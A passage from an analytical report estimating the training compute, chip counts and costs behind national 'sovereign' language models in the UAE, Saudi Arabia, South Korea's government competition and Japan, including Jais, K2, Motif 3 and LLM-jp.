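The final runs used up to 64 CS-2 systems from the American company Cerebras, in two clusters it built with G42. Each system has one processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, an unusual design that avoids much of the work of splitting a model across thousands of small chips.

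The amount of Arabic text largely set the size of the run. The developers had 624 billion Arabic tokens and wanted to use all of them. Their experiments led them to a mix that was 28% Arabic, with the rest mostly English web pages, mathematics and code, which made the total about 2.2 trillion tokens. To train for longer, they would have had to repeat the Arabic text or reduce its share of the mix, and either might have made the model worse at Arabic.

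### K2

MBZUAI's K2 models are mainly for reasoning, mathematics and code, so Arabic doesn't limit them in this way. (They are unrelated to the Chinese model Kimi K2.) The first had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with 480 A100s, according to GCC AI Research's *Large language model K2-65B launches globally*. In May 2025, the university set up an Institute of Foundation Models to do this work on a larger scale.

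The institute's K2-V2, a dense 70-billion-parameter model from December 2025, was trained from scratch in the Gulf's largest well-documented run. *K2-V2* (2025) reports 12.25 trillion tokens of pre-training, which works out to 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mid-training, which continues pre-training on more carefully chosen data and longer documents, added 2.7 trillion tokens and brought the total to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Jais 2 also has 70 billion parameters but took about a seventh as much compute because it was trained on far fewer tokens.

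The institute says it trained K2-V2 on Nvidia H200 chips, and the number of chips can be calculated from its description of how it divided the work. Each training step processed 1,200 passages of text. Each group of eight chips shared one copy of the model and handled three passages at a time, so there must have been 400 groups, or 3,200 chips. At 35% utilisation, pre-training would have taken about 54 days. Mistral used 3,000 H200s for Large 3, which it released the same month as K2-V2.

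Some of the other K2 models are adaptations, including K2-Think and K2 Think V2, neither of which involved a new pre-training run. K2-Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 2025, started from Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2* reports that K2 Think V2 started from K2-V2 instead. Its makers could then call it fully sovereign.

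In September 2026 the institute released K2-Horizon, six models trained from scratch on H200s. MBZUAI (2026) called it the largest fully open release in the history of AI, meaning that it published the training data and code along with the weights. The headline figure was 375 billion parameters, more than five times K2-V2's. The token counts below, which include mid-training, come from *K2-Horizon* (2026):

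| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 15.0 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 24 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 23.8 trillion | 9.9 × 10²³ |
| K2-Horizon 36B | 5 billion | 23.8 trillion | 6.7 × 10²³ |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ |
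| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5.6 trillion | 3.0 × 10²² |

The flagship, K2 Horizon 375B, is a mixture-of-experts model that took less than half the compute of K2-V2 to train, and less than the dense 32-billion-parameter model in its own family. Mistral's move from Large 2 to Large 3 probably followed the same pattern. Despite the smaller run, the flagship scored 30 points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark score, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026).

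The flagship used slightly more chip time than the formula gives because its training was unstable. The institute had to return to an earlier saved version 40 times, once discarding more than 4,000 of the 450,000 steps.

The six runs total about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the institute used nearly enough compute for one model at the 10²⁵ level and chose to spread it over six. This suits a university, though it is a less obvious choice for a country that wants the most capable model it can get. Four of the six models were pre-trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, so researchers can study how size and design affect a model while the data stay fixed.

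### Metabrain and Humain

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Only three came from developers outside the United States and China. Two were Mistral's, and the third was Saudi Aramco's Metabrain, trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI calls this estimate low-precision and bases it on the number of parameters and the size of the dataset. Aramco announced in 2024 that Metabrain had 250 billion parameters and was trained on 7 trillion "data points". Six times the product of these is 1.05 × 10²⁵, so Epoch AI seems to have counted each data point as a token. That may be wrong, because Aramco said the model drew on some 90 years of company records, and an oil company's records include many sensor readings. Seven trillion tokens would also be twice what Falcon-180B was trained on and far more text than one company is likely to have written, so most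 of it would have to come from elsewhere.

The figure would also be lower if Metabrain is a mixture-of-experts model, because fewer than 250 billion of its parameters would be active. If Aramco started from another developer's weights, some of the compute isn't Saudi. Aramco keeps the model for its own use, so outsiders can't test whether it performs like a model trained with that much compute. This number alone is a poor basis for any claim about Saudi Arabia's position.

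Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, is more visible. Its main models, called ALLaM, specialise in Arabic and were first developed at the Saudi government's data and AI authority. The version Humain put in its chat app in 2025 has 34 billion parameters. A dense model of that size would need 49 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, twice as many as any K2 model was trained on. Humain's run almost certainly fell well short of 10²⁵ FLOP.

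### Why so little?

All this money comes directly or indirectly from the state. Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute and MBZUAI. G42 is a company, but the UAE's national security adviser chairs it and an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund is a shareholder. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund pays for Humain, and Aramco can pay for Metabrain out of oil revenue.

None of these developers can have found the runs expensive, so something other than money has kept them small. At 35% utilisation, K2-V2 took about 5 million H200-hours, which comes to €10 million at the illustrative €2 an hour used above for Mistral. The experiments, staff and data would have cost more, but Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds manage well over a trillion dollars.

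Limited access to chips, the usual explanation, applies more to the largest runs than to those that Gulf developers carried out. Since 2023 the Gulf states have needed American licences to import Nvidia's best processors, and for long periods the US government was slow to grant them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs tens of thousands of chips, so this must have mattered to anyone planning one. But K2-V2's 3,200 chips could have reached 10²⁵ FLOP in about three and a half months, and Falcon-180B shows that a Gulf developer could also rent chips. Gulf developers had enough chips for runs on the scale of Mistral's, but used them for other things.

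Experienced staff may have been scarcer. Fourteen people signed the Falcon-180B paper in November 2023, and only three of them signed the Falcon2-11B report eight months later. Authorship is an imperfect guide to who works where, but this suggests high turnover for a team that had just trained one of the largest models in the world. MBZUAI has partly dealt with the problem by hiring researchers where they already live. Its Institute of Foundation Models has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi, and Middle East AI News describes the Silicon Valley office, in Sunnyvale, as its anchor. This may work well, but it makes the model a little less sovereign, since some of the people who know how to train it live under American law.

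Hosting American companies has also been a tempting alternative for the Gulf governments. Abu Dhabi is building a very large data centre campus, with OpenAI among its first users. A host government gets rent, a close relationship with Washington and nearby access to models much better than its own. Training K2-V2 took about an eightieth of the compute used for Grok 4, and a country that can have the larger model in its own data centres may reasonably doubt that it is worth spending years trying to catch up.

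This is probably the best explanation for why there has been no really large run, but it is inferred from what the governments have paid for, and their statements often suggest otherwise. When K2-Horizon came out, MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, called the UAE "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it". The American order of June 2026 also weakened the case for hosting, because it applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so having the servers in Abu Dhabi would not have helped.

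## What have the teams in South Korea's national competition trained?

South Korea's government makes companies compete for its help and cuts the weakest about every six months, whereas the Gulf governments each fund one or two favoured laboratories. The South Korean competitors have produced models with up to 750 billion parameters, but no training run with a known token count used more than about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the compute used for the Emirati K2-V2 and about an eighth of the estimate for Mistral Large 4.

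The Korean figures are mostly reliable because the teams publish technical reports, most of which give active parameters and training tokens. SK Telecom also reports which chips it used and how long its runs lasted, so both formulas can be tried on the same model.

### How the competition works

In June 2025 the science ministry announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project, which aimed to produce a sovereign model with 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Fifteen consortia applied and ten passed a document review. The ministry chose five in August 2025, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, written by Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Their leaders were Naver Cloud, part of the country's main search company; LG AI Research, the laboratory of the LG conglomerate; SK Telecom, the largest mobile operator; NC AI,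 an offshoot of a video game company; and Upstage, a start-up.

The plan was to go from five teams to four, then three, then two by the end of 2026, and to give the two winners more resources for larger models in 2027. At each stage, a team can earn up to 40 points from benchmarks, 35 from a panel of outside experts, and 25 from people who try the models.

The state supplies chips, data and money for hiring. For the first stage, it rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s from two of the teams, SK Telecom and Naver, and shared them among the other three. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly by paying Korean companies for books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use, and gave each team about $2 million to buy its own data. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, which only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the total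 budget at around $350 million, roughly a twentieth of the equity Mistral has raised.

In the first evaluation, in January 2026, NC AI came last, and the ministry also disqualified Naver, whose model used image and audio components from Alibaba's Qwen. That left one team fewer than planned, so the ministry held a supplementary round, which Motif Technologies won. Motif is a start-up that had split off from Moreh, a Korean AI software company, a year earlier.

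### What Korean companies had trained before

Korean companies were training large models well before the state became involved. In 2021, Naver trained an 82-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA on 300 billion tokens, using about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. LG trained EXAONE 3.5 32B, a dense model from 2024, on 6.5 trillion tokens (1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and its successor, EXAONE 4.0 32B, on 14 trillion (2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP). LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B in July 2025, a month before the ministry chose its teams, so the company had already completed a larger training run than that of any first-stage entry with a known token count.

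Other entrants had relied on foreign weights. Upstage built its Solar 10.7B from Mistral 7B, and SK Telecom built A.X 4.0 from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The competition ended that practice because its rules allow foreign designs but require each team to train every component itself from scratch. It has increased the independence and total size of Korean models much more than the amount of compute used to train them.

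### The runs

| Model | Stage | Parameters, total / active | Training tokens | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 1 | 236 billion / 23 billion | 11 trillion | State-supplied | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | 1 | 519 billion / 33 billion | 9.3–10 trillion | 1,024, then 1,536 H200s | 1.8–2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Solar Open 100B (Upstage) | 1 | 103 billion / 12 billion | 19.7 trillion | 480 B200s | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
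| HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think (Naver) | 1 | 32 billion / 32 billion | – | – | 1.9 × 10²³ per trillion tokens |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | 2 | 750 billion / 37 billion | – | – | Very roughly 1–2.5 × 10²⁴, on top of K-EXAONE |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 2 | 688 billion / 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 512 B200s | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 2 | 250 billion / 15 billion | 11.9 trillion | – | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
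| Motif 3 (Motif) | 2 | 314 billion / 13 billion | 12.5 trillion | B200s, from a cluster of 768 | 9.9 × 10²³ |

Each figure comes from the first formula and should be right to within perhaps 20%, except those for the two models without a token count. Naver's entry is a dense model, so training it on 8 trillion tokens would have taken as much compute as K-EXAONE. The figures don't include NC AI's first-stage model, VAETKI.

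### The first stage

LG's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) puts the model's training compute at 1.52 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. It also says that earlier Korean models had stopped at tens of billions of parameters because the country was short of AI chips and of data centres to put them in. LG trained K-EXAONE with the state's help. If the three teams split the rented chips evenly, LG had the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Training would then have taken 51 days at 35% utilisation or 89 days at 20%, either of which would fit between August and the end of the year.

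SK Telecom's A.X K1 shows what happens between a compute budget and a finished run. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the company planned on 1,024 H200s for 75 days and assumed that each would perform 384 trillion operations a second, or 39% of the chip's 16-bit peak:

1,024 chips × 6.48 million seconds × 384 trillion FLOP/s = 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The chips were far slower than that at first. In an early test, each performed 95 trillion operations a second, under 10% of peak. The engineers had spread each set of experts over 32 chips in four servers, so tokens had to cross the relatively slow links between servers at every layer. Keeping each set within the eight chips of one server nearly tripled the speed, to 261 trillion. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic and merging some steps of the calculation raised it to 302 trillion. SK Telecom also increased the number of chips to 1,536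 after several days to make up the shortfall.

Even so, the run fell short of its budget. The company says it trained on about 10 trillion tokens, but the stages it lists add up to 9.26 trillion, so the estimate ranges from 1.8 to 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 73 days on 1,536 chips, that averages about 200 trillion operations a second per chip, or 20% of peak. The 302 trillion figure came from a test on 512 chips. The full run was presumably slower because of the slower early period, interruptions and the difficulty of coordinating three times as many chips.

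That 20% utilisation is also a reason to prefer a lower compute estimate for Mistral's Large 4, another mixture-of-experts model. At the same utilisation, its training run would have used close to 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.7 × 10²⁵.

With a similar compute budget, Upstage chose fewer active parameters and more training tokens than SK Telecom. It had 480 B200s for three months and wanted to train on 20 trillion tokens. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes how Upstage used these figures to set a target of about 10 billion active parameters, though the final model has 12 billion. SK Telecom's model activates nearly three times as many parameters for each token but was trained on half as many tokens, so the two runs differ in compute by less than half.

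Upstage had difficulty finding 20 trillion tokens because Korean makes up only 0.8% of the indexed web. It used other open models to generate 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which reached 64% of the mix in the later phases of training. The Jais developers in Abu Dhabi limited the length of their run because of a similar shortage of Arabic text, whereas Upstage's run was limited by chips and time.

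### The second stage

The second-stage models, which came out in the summer of 2026, have more parameters than their predecessors. SK Telecom's has a third more, and Upstage's has two and a half times as many. But both took less compute to train, by 10–20% for SK Telecom's and by a quarter for Upstage's.

SK Telecom trained A.X K2 from scratch on 512 B200s for about 70 days, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). It had about 16.2 trillion tokens of usable text but only enough time to train on half, so it picked the half it judged most valuable. With 33 billion active parameters and 8.2 trillion tokens, the run comes to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 520 trillion operations a second per chip. That is 21% of a Blackwell chip's 16-bit peak, almost the same as for A.X K1.

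The chips did more computation than this suggests. To save memory, SK Telecom discarded the intermediate results of each forward pass and recalculated them when the backward pass needed them, which added about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. Training compute figures conventionally exclude this repeated work because it adds nothing to what the model learns. If it is included, the chips ran at about 28% of peak.

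Upstage initialized Solar Open 2 partly with weights from Solar Open 100B. Epoch AI counts inherited compute in full, which would add the first model's 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and more than double Solar Open 2's training compute, to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Upstage reused only 5.7 billion weights, or 2.3% of the new model, and initialized the rest randomly.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of how much these weights helped. Upstage trained two copies of a slightly smaller model, one with the inherited weights and one without. The first reached a given level of error after 12.6 billion tokens and the second after 21.5 billion. The saving of about 9 billion tokens is less than 0.1% of the 11.9 trillion tokens in the full run. The gap was still widening at that point, so the true saving may be several times greater, but it would still be small. It is therefore sensible to count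 only the 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of Solar Open 2's own run as its training compute.

K-EXAONE 2.0 is a harder case because LG made it by "upcycling" K-EXAONE. LG added layers to the trained model, widened the existing ones, and continued pre-training from the trained weights. All of the first model's compute contributed to the second, and all of it counts as Korean because LG did both runs. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, the model's page on Hugging Face, gives 37 billion active parameters but no number of tokens for the additional training.

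The number of chips LG received puts a rough limit on its additional training. In the first half of 2026 the state provided about 768 B200s, evidently to each team, since Motif alone had that many. If LG used its whole allocation for ten weeks at the speed SK Telecom achieved, the additional training took 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for about 11 trillion tokens. Training on 5 trillion tokens would have taken 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the inherited 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is between about 2.6 and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It could be higher if LG also used its own chips.

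By that estimate, more compute went into K-EXAONE 2.0 than into any other model in the competition, and perhaps more than into EXAONE 4.0. LG AI Research announced it as the largest foundation model developed in Korea. It has more than three times as many parameters as its predecessor, but probably only about twice the compute.

### Motif 3 and its $15 million

Motif trained its model with the least compute of the four and got the best benchmark scores. The company has fewer than 30 employees and had raised $17 million. It used 768 B200 GPUs. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the compute used for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million at current prices.

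The final run is easy to calculate. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 13.2 billion active parameters and approximately 12.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 13.2 billion × 12.5 trillion = 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP

The $15 million sets a ceiling on everything Motif did, including that run. Kan and colleagues don't give the price of a chip-hour, so it has to be assumed. At $4 an hour for a B200, the money buys 3.75 million hours. Using SK Telecom's speed, which it achieved on the same chip and also with 8-bit arithmetic:

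3.75 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 520 trillion FLOP/s = 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A price of $3 would raise this estimate to 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a price of $5 would lower it to 5.6 × 10²⁴. A separate estimate from the number of chips is close to the lower figure. Motif joined the competition in February 2026 and released its model in July. Running continuously over those months, 768 chips would provide just under 3 million hours, or about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Motif may have had some chips before February, but it would have needed far more chips or far better utilisation to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

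So the final run used about a seventh of the compute that the money could have bought. At SK Telecom's speed, it would have occupied the cluster for about a month and cost roughly $2 million. The rest is spending that the training compute figure doesn't include. Motif compared designs on models with about 10 billion parameters. After pre-training, it trained seven specialist versions of Motif 3, for subjects such as mathematics and software engineering, and then trained a single model to imitate all seven. Chips also cost money when they sit idle or when a run fails.

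Kan and colleagues conclude that a model of this quality is well within the budget of every major nation state. The $15 million estimate supports this for compute, but a country starting from nothing would have to spend more. The estimate excludes salaries, and Nvidia had already collected and cleaned about 70% of the pre-training text, which it released for free in its Nemotron collection. Motif is very unlikely to have paid the $15 million alone, because that would have used up nearly all the money it had raised. Its 768 chips match the state's allocation for the first half of 2026, which suggests that South Korean taxpayers covered most of the cost.

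Motif's tokens are also slightly larger than other developers', because the tokenizer it built, the program that cuts text into tokens, can treat a common phrase such as "of the" as a single token. Motif trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, and it estimates that the tokenizers of other recent open models would cut the same text into more than 15 trillion. The compute figure doesn't change, because it depends on the number of tokens and not their length, but Motif processed about a fifth more text with the same amount of compute. This difference in token size also makes comparisons of token counts between these models inexact.

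### Why the ministry cut Motif

On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage would advance and that Motif was eliminated. Motif 3 had scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, against 37 for Upstage's model, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's. The ministry called Motif 3 the best model from outside the United States and China.

It did not publish the teams' individual scores, but Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, gives the averages and the distance between the best and worst team in each category:

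| Category | Points available | Average score | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

Benchmarks carried the most points, but the teams' scores differed more in the user tests. Kan and colleagues report that Motif came first on benchmarks and last in both of the other categories. Its benchmark lead was at most 4 points, so lower scores in the other categories could easily erase it.

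Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who announced the result, said Motif had outstanding technology but had done somewhat worse on usability and applicability. The ministry praised LG for reliability and risk management, SK Telecom for its large commercial deployments, and Upstage for putting its model into the Daum web portal and working with the Korean chipmaker FuriosaAI. Most of these strengths are easier for an established company, or one with established partners, to offer than for a start-up with fewer than 30 people.

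Motif filed a formal objection. It said it didn't want to be reinstated, but it asked for the detailed scores and the experts' reasoning, and asked whether users had known whose model they were testing. It also criticized the formula for the benchmark points. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Intelligence Index was worth 25 points, and that Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to about 4 points in the evaluation.

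If the ministry treats the index as a mark out of 100 and takes a quarter of it, Motif would get 11.75 points and LG 7.75. No model comes near 100, so this method makes the differences between the teams look small. If the ministry had given the best entrant the full 25 points and marked the others in proportion, Motif's lead would have been 8.5 points instead of 4.

This could have changed which team was eliminated. Motif could have lost at most 7.4 points to any other team in the expert and user categories combined. If Motif also had the best benchmark results overall and LG the worst, a lead of 8.5 points on the index would have kept Motif ahead of LG, and another team would have been eliminated. This can't be confirmed unless the ministry's scores are made public.

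The ministry answered that the project values practical use as well as performance, and that it had raised the weight of usability in the expert assessment from 10 points to 15. It said it had agreed the criteria with the companies and announced them in advance, and had been careful about what it disclosed to avoid harming the companies. It promised a final decision on the objection within 15 days.

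This is a fair defence of the weights, but a weaker one of how the ministry gathered the scores. A government that wants its ministries and industries to adopt a model has good reason to care whether people like using it, and Motif knew the rules when it entered. But the widest gap was in user testing, and according to Kan and colleagues, none of that testing was blind, so participants could have favoured names they knew. The experts graded criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", which are hard to check from outside. Kan and colleagues also heard that some reviewers worried that foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad, and found this odd because the competition requires the teams to publish their technology anyway.

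The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, partly agreed with Motif's objection. On the day Motif made it public, he said the government needed to consider whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI changes every three to six months.

### A limit built into the contest

The competition's format keeps the training runs small. A team has about six months to prepare its data, test its design, pre-train, post-train and submit, which leaves perhaps ten weeks for the main run. Each team also gets only a share of the state's chips. For the third stage, in the second half of 2026, the ministry promised each of the three remaining teams about 1,000 B200s. At SK Telecom's training speed, ten weeks on that many chips comes to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only slightly more than LG used for EXAONE 4.0 before the competition began.

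A single team with all 3,000 chips could reach about 9.5 × 10²⁴ in the same time, which would put it level with Mistral. The ministry has instead chosen to keep several teams in training. This gives more engineers experience in training a large model and offers some protection against backing the wrong company, but each team's run is smaller. In August the ministry had not decided whether to continue the project beyond the third stage, or how to fit it together with a separate 4.7 trillion won plan for a frontier model.

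## How large are the runs behind Japan's national models?

Japan's government has spread its support more widely than South Korea's, paying for computing time for dozens of companies, universities and research institutes since 2023. The largest resulting run with a known token count used about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than LG used for EXAONE 4.0 and a little over a third of what the Emirati K2-V2 used. In June 2026 the industry ministry changed its approach and promised up to 1 trillion yen to a single new company, Noetra, whose first model is due by March 2027.

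### LLM-jp

The best-documented runs are those of LLM-jp, an open research community that the National Institute of Informatics (NII) organises for Japan's universities and companies. It began in May 2023 as a volunteer study group of 30 language researchers. According to NII (2025), one of their concerns was that a few organisations were developing large models out of public view. By March 2026, LLM-jp had more than 2,600 members.

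Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe two models that the group trained from scratch. One is dense, with 8.6 billion parameters. The other is a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active. Each learned from 10.5 trillion tokens in pre-training and about 1.2 trillion more in mid-training:

6 × 8.6 billion × 11.7 trillion = 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP

6 × 3.8 billion × 11.7 trillion = 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

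The model with fewer total parameters therefore took more than twice as much compute. The team used H200 chips in ABCI, a cluster run by the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research body. At 35% utilisation, the 8-billion-parameter run would have taken 20 days on 1,000 of those chips.

A third member of the family, a dense model with 33.2 billion parameters, appeared in the summer of 2026. LLM-jp reports the same training total of 11.7 trillion tokens for it, which implies 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the other two runs combined. Open models of about 30 billion parameters were popular at the time, and Murata (2026), in *Why are 30B-class open models "hot" right now?*, notes that Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba had all just released them.

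Liu and colleagues also report the experiments they ran to choose their training data, which most developers do not publish. For the first phase of pre-training, they tested 13 mixtures of text, training a 7.7-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens of each. These 13 runs used 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Eight shorter trials for the second phase and 16 for mid-training bring the total to 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about two-thirds of the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter model itself.

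The trials mattered because Japanese text is scarce. LLM-jp had about 700 billion Japanese tokens and 17.8 trillion English ones. Sampling every source in proportion to its size would have made the mixture 3.5% Japanese. The team's chosen weights raised that to roughly 16%. After about 6 trillion training tokens, the team had used its main Japanese sources once and continued by repeating them. The developers of Jais 2 in Abu Dhabi had a similar amount of Arabic text and stopped training at about 2.2 trillion tokens.

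The weights of these models were trained from scratch, but Chinese and American models shaped some of the training data. The team avoided data made with Meta's Llama models, because Llama's licence might have restricted what others could do with the result. It therefore rebuilt two public datasets, using Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to grade web pages for educational value and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to select and rewrite mathematical text. Using foreign models to prepare data is a much weaker dependence than starting from foreign weights, since neither company can take the finished model away.

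### Why the newer models are smaller

LLM-jp's previous large model had 172 billion parameters. The group chose that size to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. A trial on ABCI had already exposed one danger, which *LLM-jp* (2024) calls loss spikes: sudden jumps in the model's error that can ruin a run. In September 2024, NII (2024) released a preview that had completed about a third of its 2.1 trillion training tokens. The group finished the rest by the end of the year:

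6 × 172 billion × 2.1 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The new 33-billion-parameter model took almost exactly the same amount of compute, because LLM-jp cut the parameters to a fifth and used more than five times as many tokens.

The older model was trained on only 12 tokens per parameter, and the new dense model on about 350. The Chinchilla study put the best ratio for a fixed amount of training compute at around 20. As with Falcon2-11B, the benefit is a model that is easier to run. In 16-bit form, the old model's weights take up 344 gigabytes, more than four H100s can hold, while the new model's take up 66 and fit on one. This matters to Liu and colleagues, who argue that people should be able to adapt and operate a sovereign model themselves.

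The next model will probably have many more parameters without a larger training run. In *Release of New Japanese LLMs, "LLM-jp-4 8B" and "LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B"*, NII promises a mixture-of-experts model with 332 billion parameters, 31 billion of them active, by March 2027. If it is trained on the same 11.7 trillion tokens, it would again take 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The September 2026 update improved only the post-training of the three existing models, according to NII's *LLM-jp-4.1 series released* (2026).

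### Fugaku-LLM

Before Japan had many AI chips, one group tried to do without them. Fugaku, the national supercomputer in Kobe, was the fastest in the world when it opened in 2020, but it contains no GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. It runs on general-purpose processors that Fujitsu designed mainly for scientific simulation. In May 2024 Fujitsu, the research institute RIKEN and several universities and companies released Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter model they had trained on 380 billion tokens:

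6 × 13 billion × 380 billion = 3.0 × 10²² FLOP

According to The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024), Fugaku could do this because its processors handle 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic as well as the 64-bit arithmetic that simulations need. Adapting the software was harder because the usual training programs were written for GPUs. The team made matrix multiplication about six times faster by rewriting its routines, and tripled the speed of communication between processors.

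The Fugaku run was an engineering achievement, and unlike any of the later runs, it gave Japan a model trained on home-designed processors. But those processors are too slow to make a larger run practical. Each can perform at most 13.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so one H100 has the peak speed of 73 of them. The team used 13,824 processors, equal at peak to about 190 H100s, which would finish the same run in under a week at 35% utilisation. All of Fugaku, with nearly 159,000 processors, has only about a third of the peak 16-bit speed of ABCI's roughly 6,100 H200s. RIKEN and Fujitsu have brought in Nvidia to supply GPUs for Fugaku's successor.

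### The companies and a second state institute

SoftBank, the telephone and investment group, develops its Sarashina models through a subsidiary, SB Intuitions. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024), a comparison of 35 models, lists Sarashina2 among the Japanese models trained from scratch. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on 2.1 trillion tokens, half of them Japanese, which works out to 8.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. In November 2024 the company released Sarashina2-8x70B, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters (SB Intuitions, 2024). It built this model by copying parts of the 70-billion-parameter model into eight experts and training further. Without a token count for the further training, the higher parameter count is not evidence of a much larger run.

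Like LLM-jp, the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks started with a large model and then moved to smaller ones. Preferred Networks says its subsidiary began work on PLaMo-100B in February 2024 and completed pre-training in May. The model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest of the company's later PLaMo 3 base models has 31 billion parameters.

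PFN developed those models with the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state institute that has collected Japanese web pages for many years. The latest commercial version, PLaMo 3.1 Prime, came out in October 2026. Akinai (2026), in *PFN releases domestic generative AI "PLaMo 3.1 Prime"*, reports that the company acknowledges the model trails every rival it was compared with in mathematics, code and web search. Its selling point is that customers can run it on their own premises and use it to research confidential documents there.

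NICT may also have carried out Japan's largest run. NICT's *Building an LLM faithful to Japanese culture and identity* describes a 208-billion-parameter model that the institute trained from scratch on ABCI by March 2026, using 12 terabytes of Japanese text. It gives no token count, but a Japanese character usually takes up three bytes and a token covers perhaps one and a half to two characters, so the text comes to roughly 2 to 2.7 trillion tokens. The run took 2.5 to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the model is dense and was trained on the text once, much less if it is a mixture-of-experts model, and more if NICT added a lot of English.

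| Model | Parameters, total / active | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku-LLM | 13 billion / 13 billion | 0.38 trillion | 3.0 × 10²² |
| Sarashina2-70B | 70 billion / 70 billion | 2.1 trillion | 8.8 × 10²³ |
| PLaMo-100B | 100 billion / 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| LLM-jp 172B | 172 billion / 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.6 billion / 8.6 billion | 11.7 trillion | 6.0 × 10²³ |
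| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 32 billion / 3.8 billion | 11.7 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| LLM-jp-4 33B | 33 billion / 33 billion | 11.7 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| NICT 208B | 208 billion / – | – | Very roughly 2.5–3.3 × 10²⁴, if dense |

NTT, the former telephone monopoly, also trained its tsuzumi models from scratch and has deliberately kept them small. Tsuzumi 2, from October 2025, has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single GPU. Training it would have taken 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens, so NTT would have needed about 13 trillion tokens to match the compute of LLM-jp's largest run.

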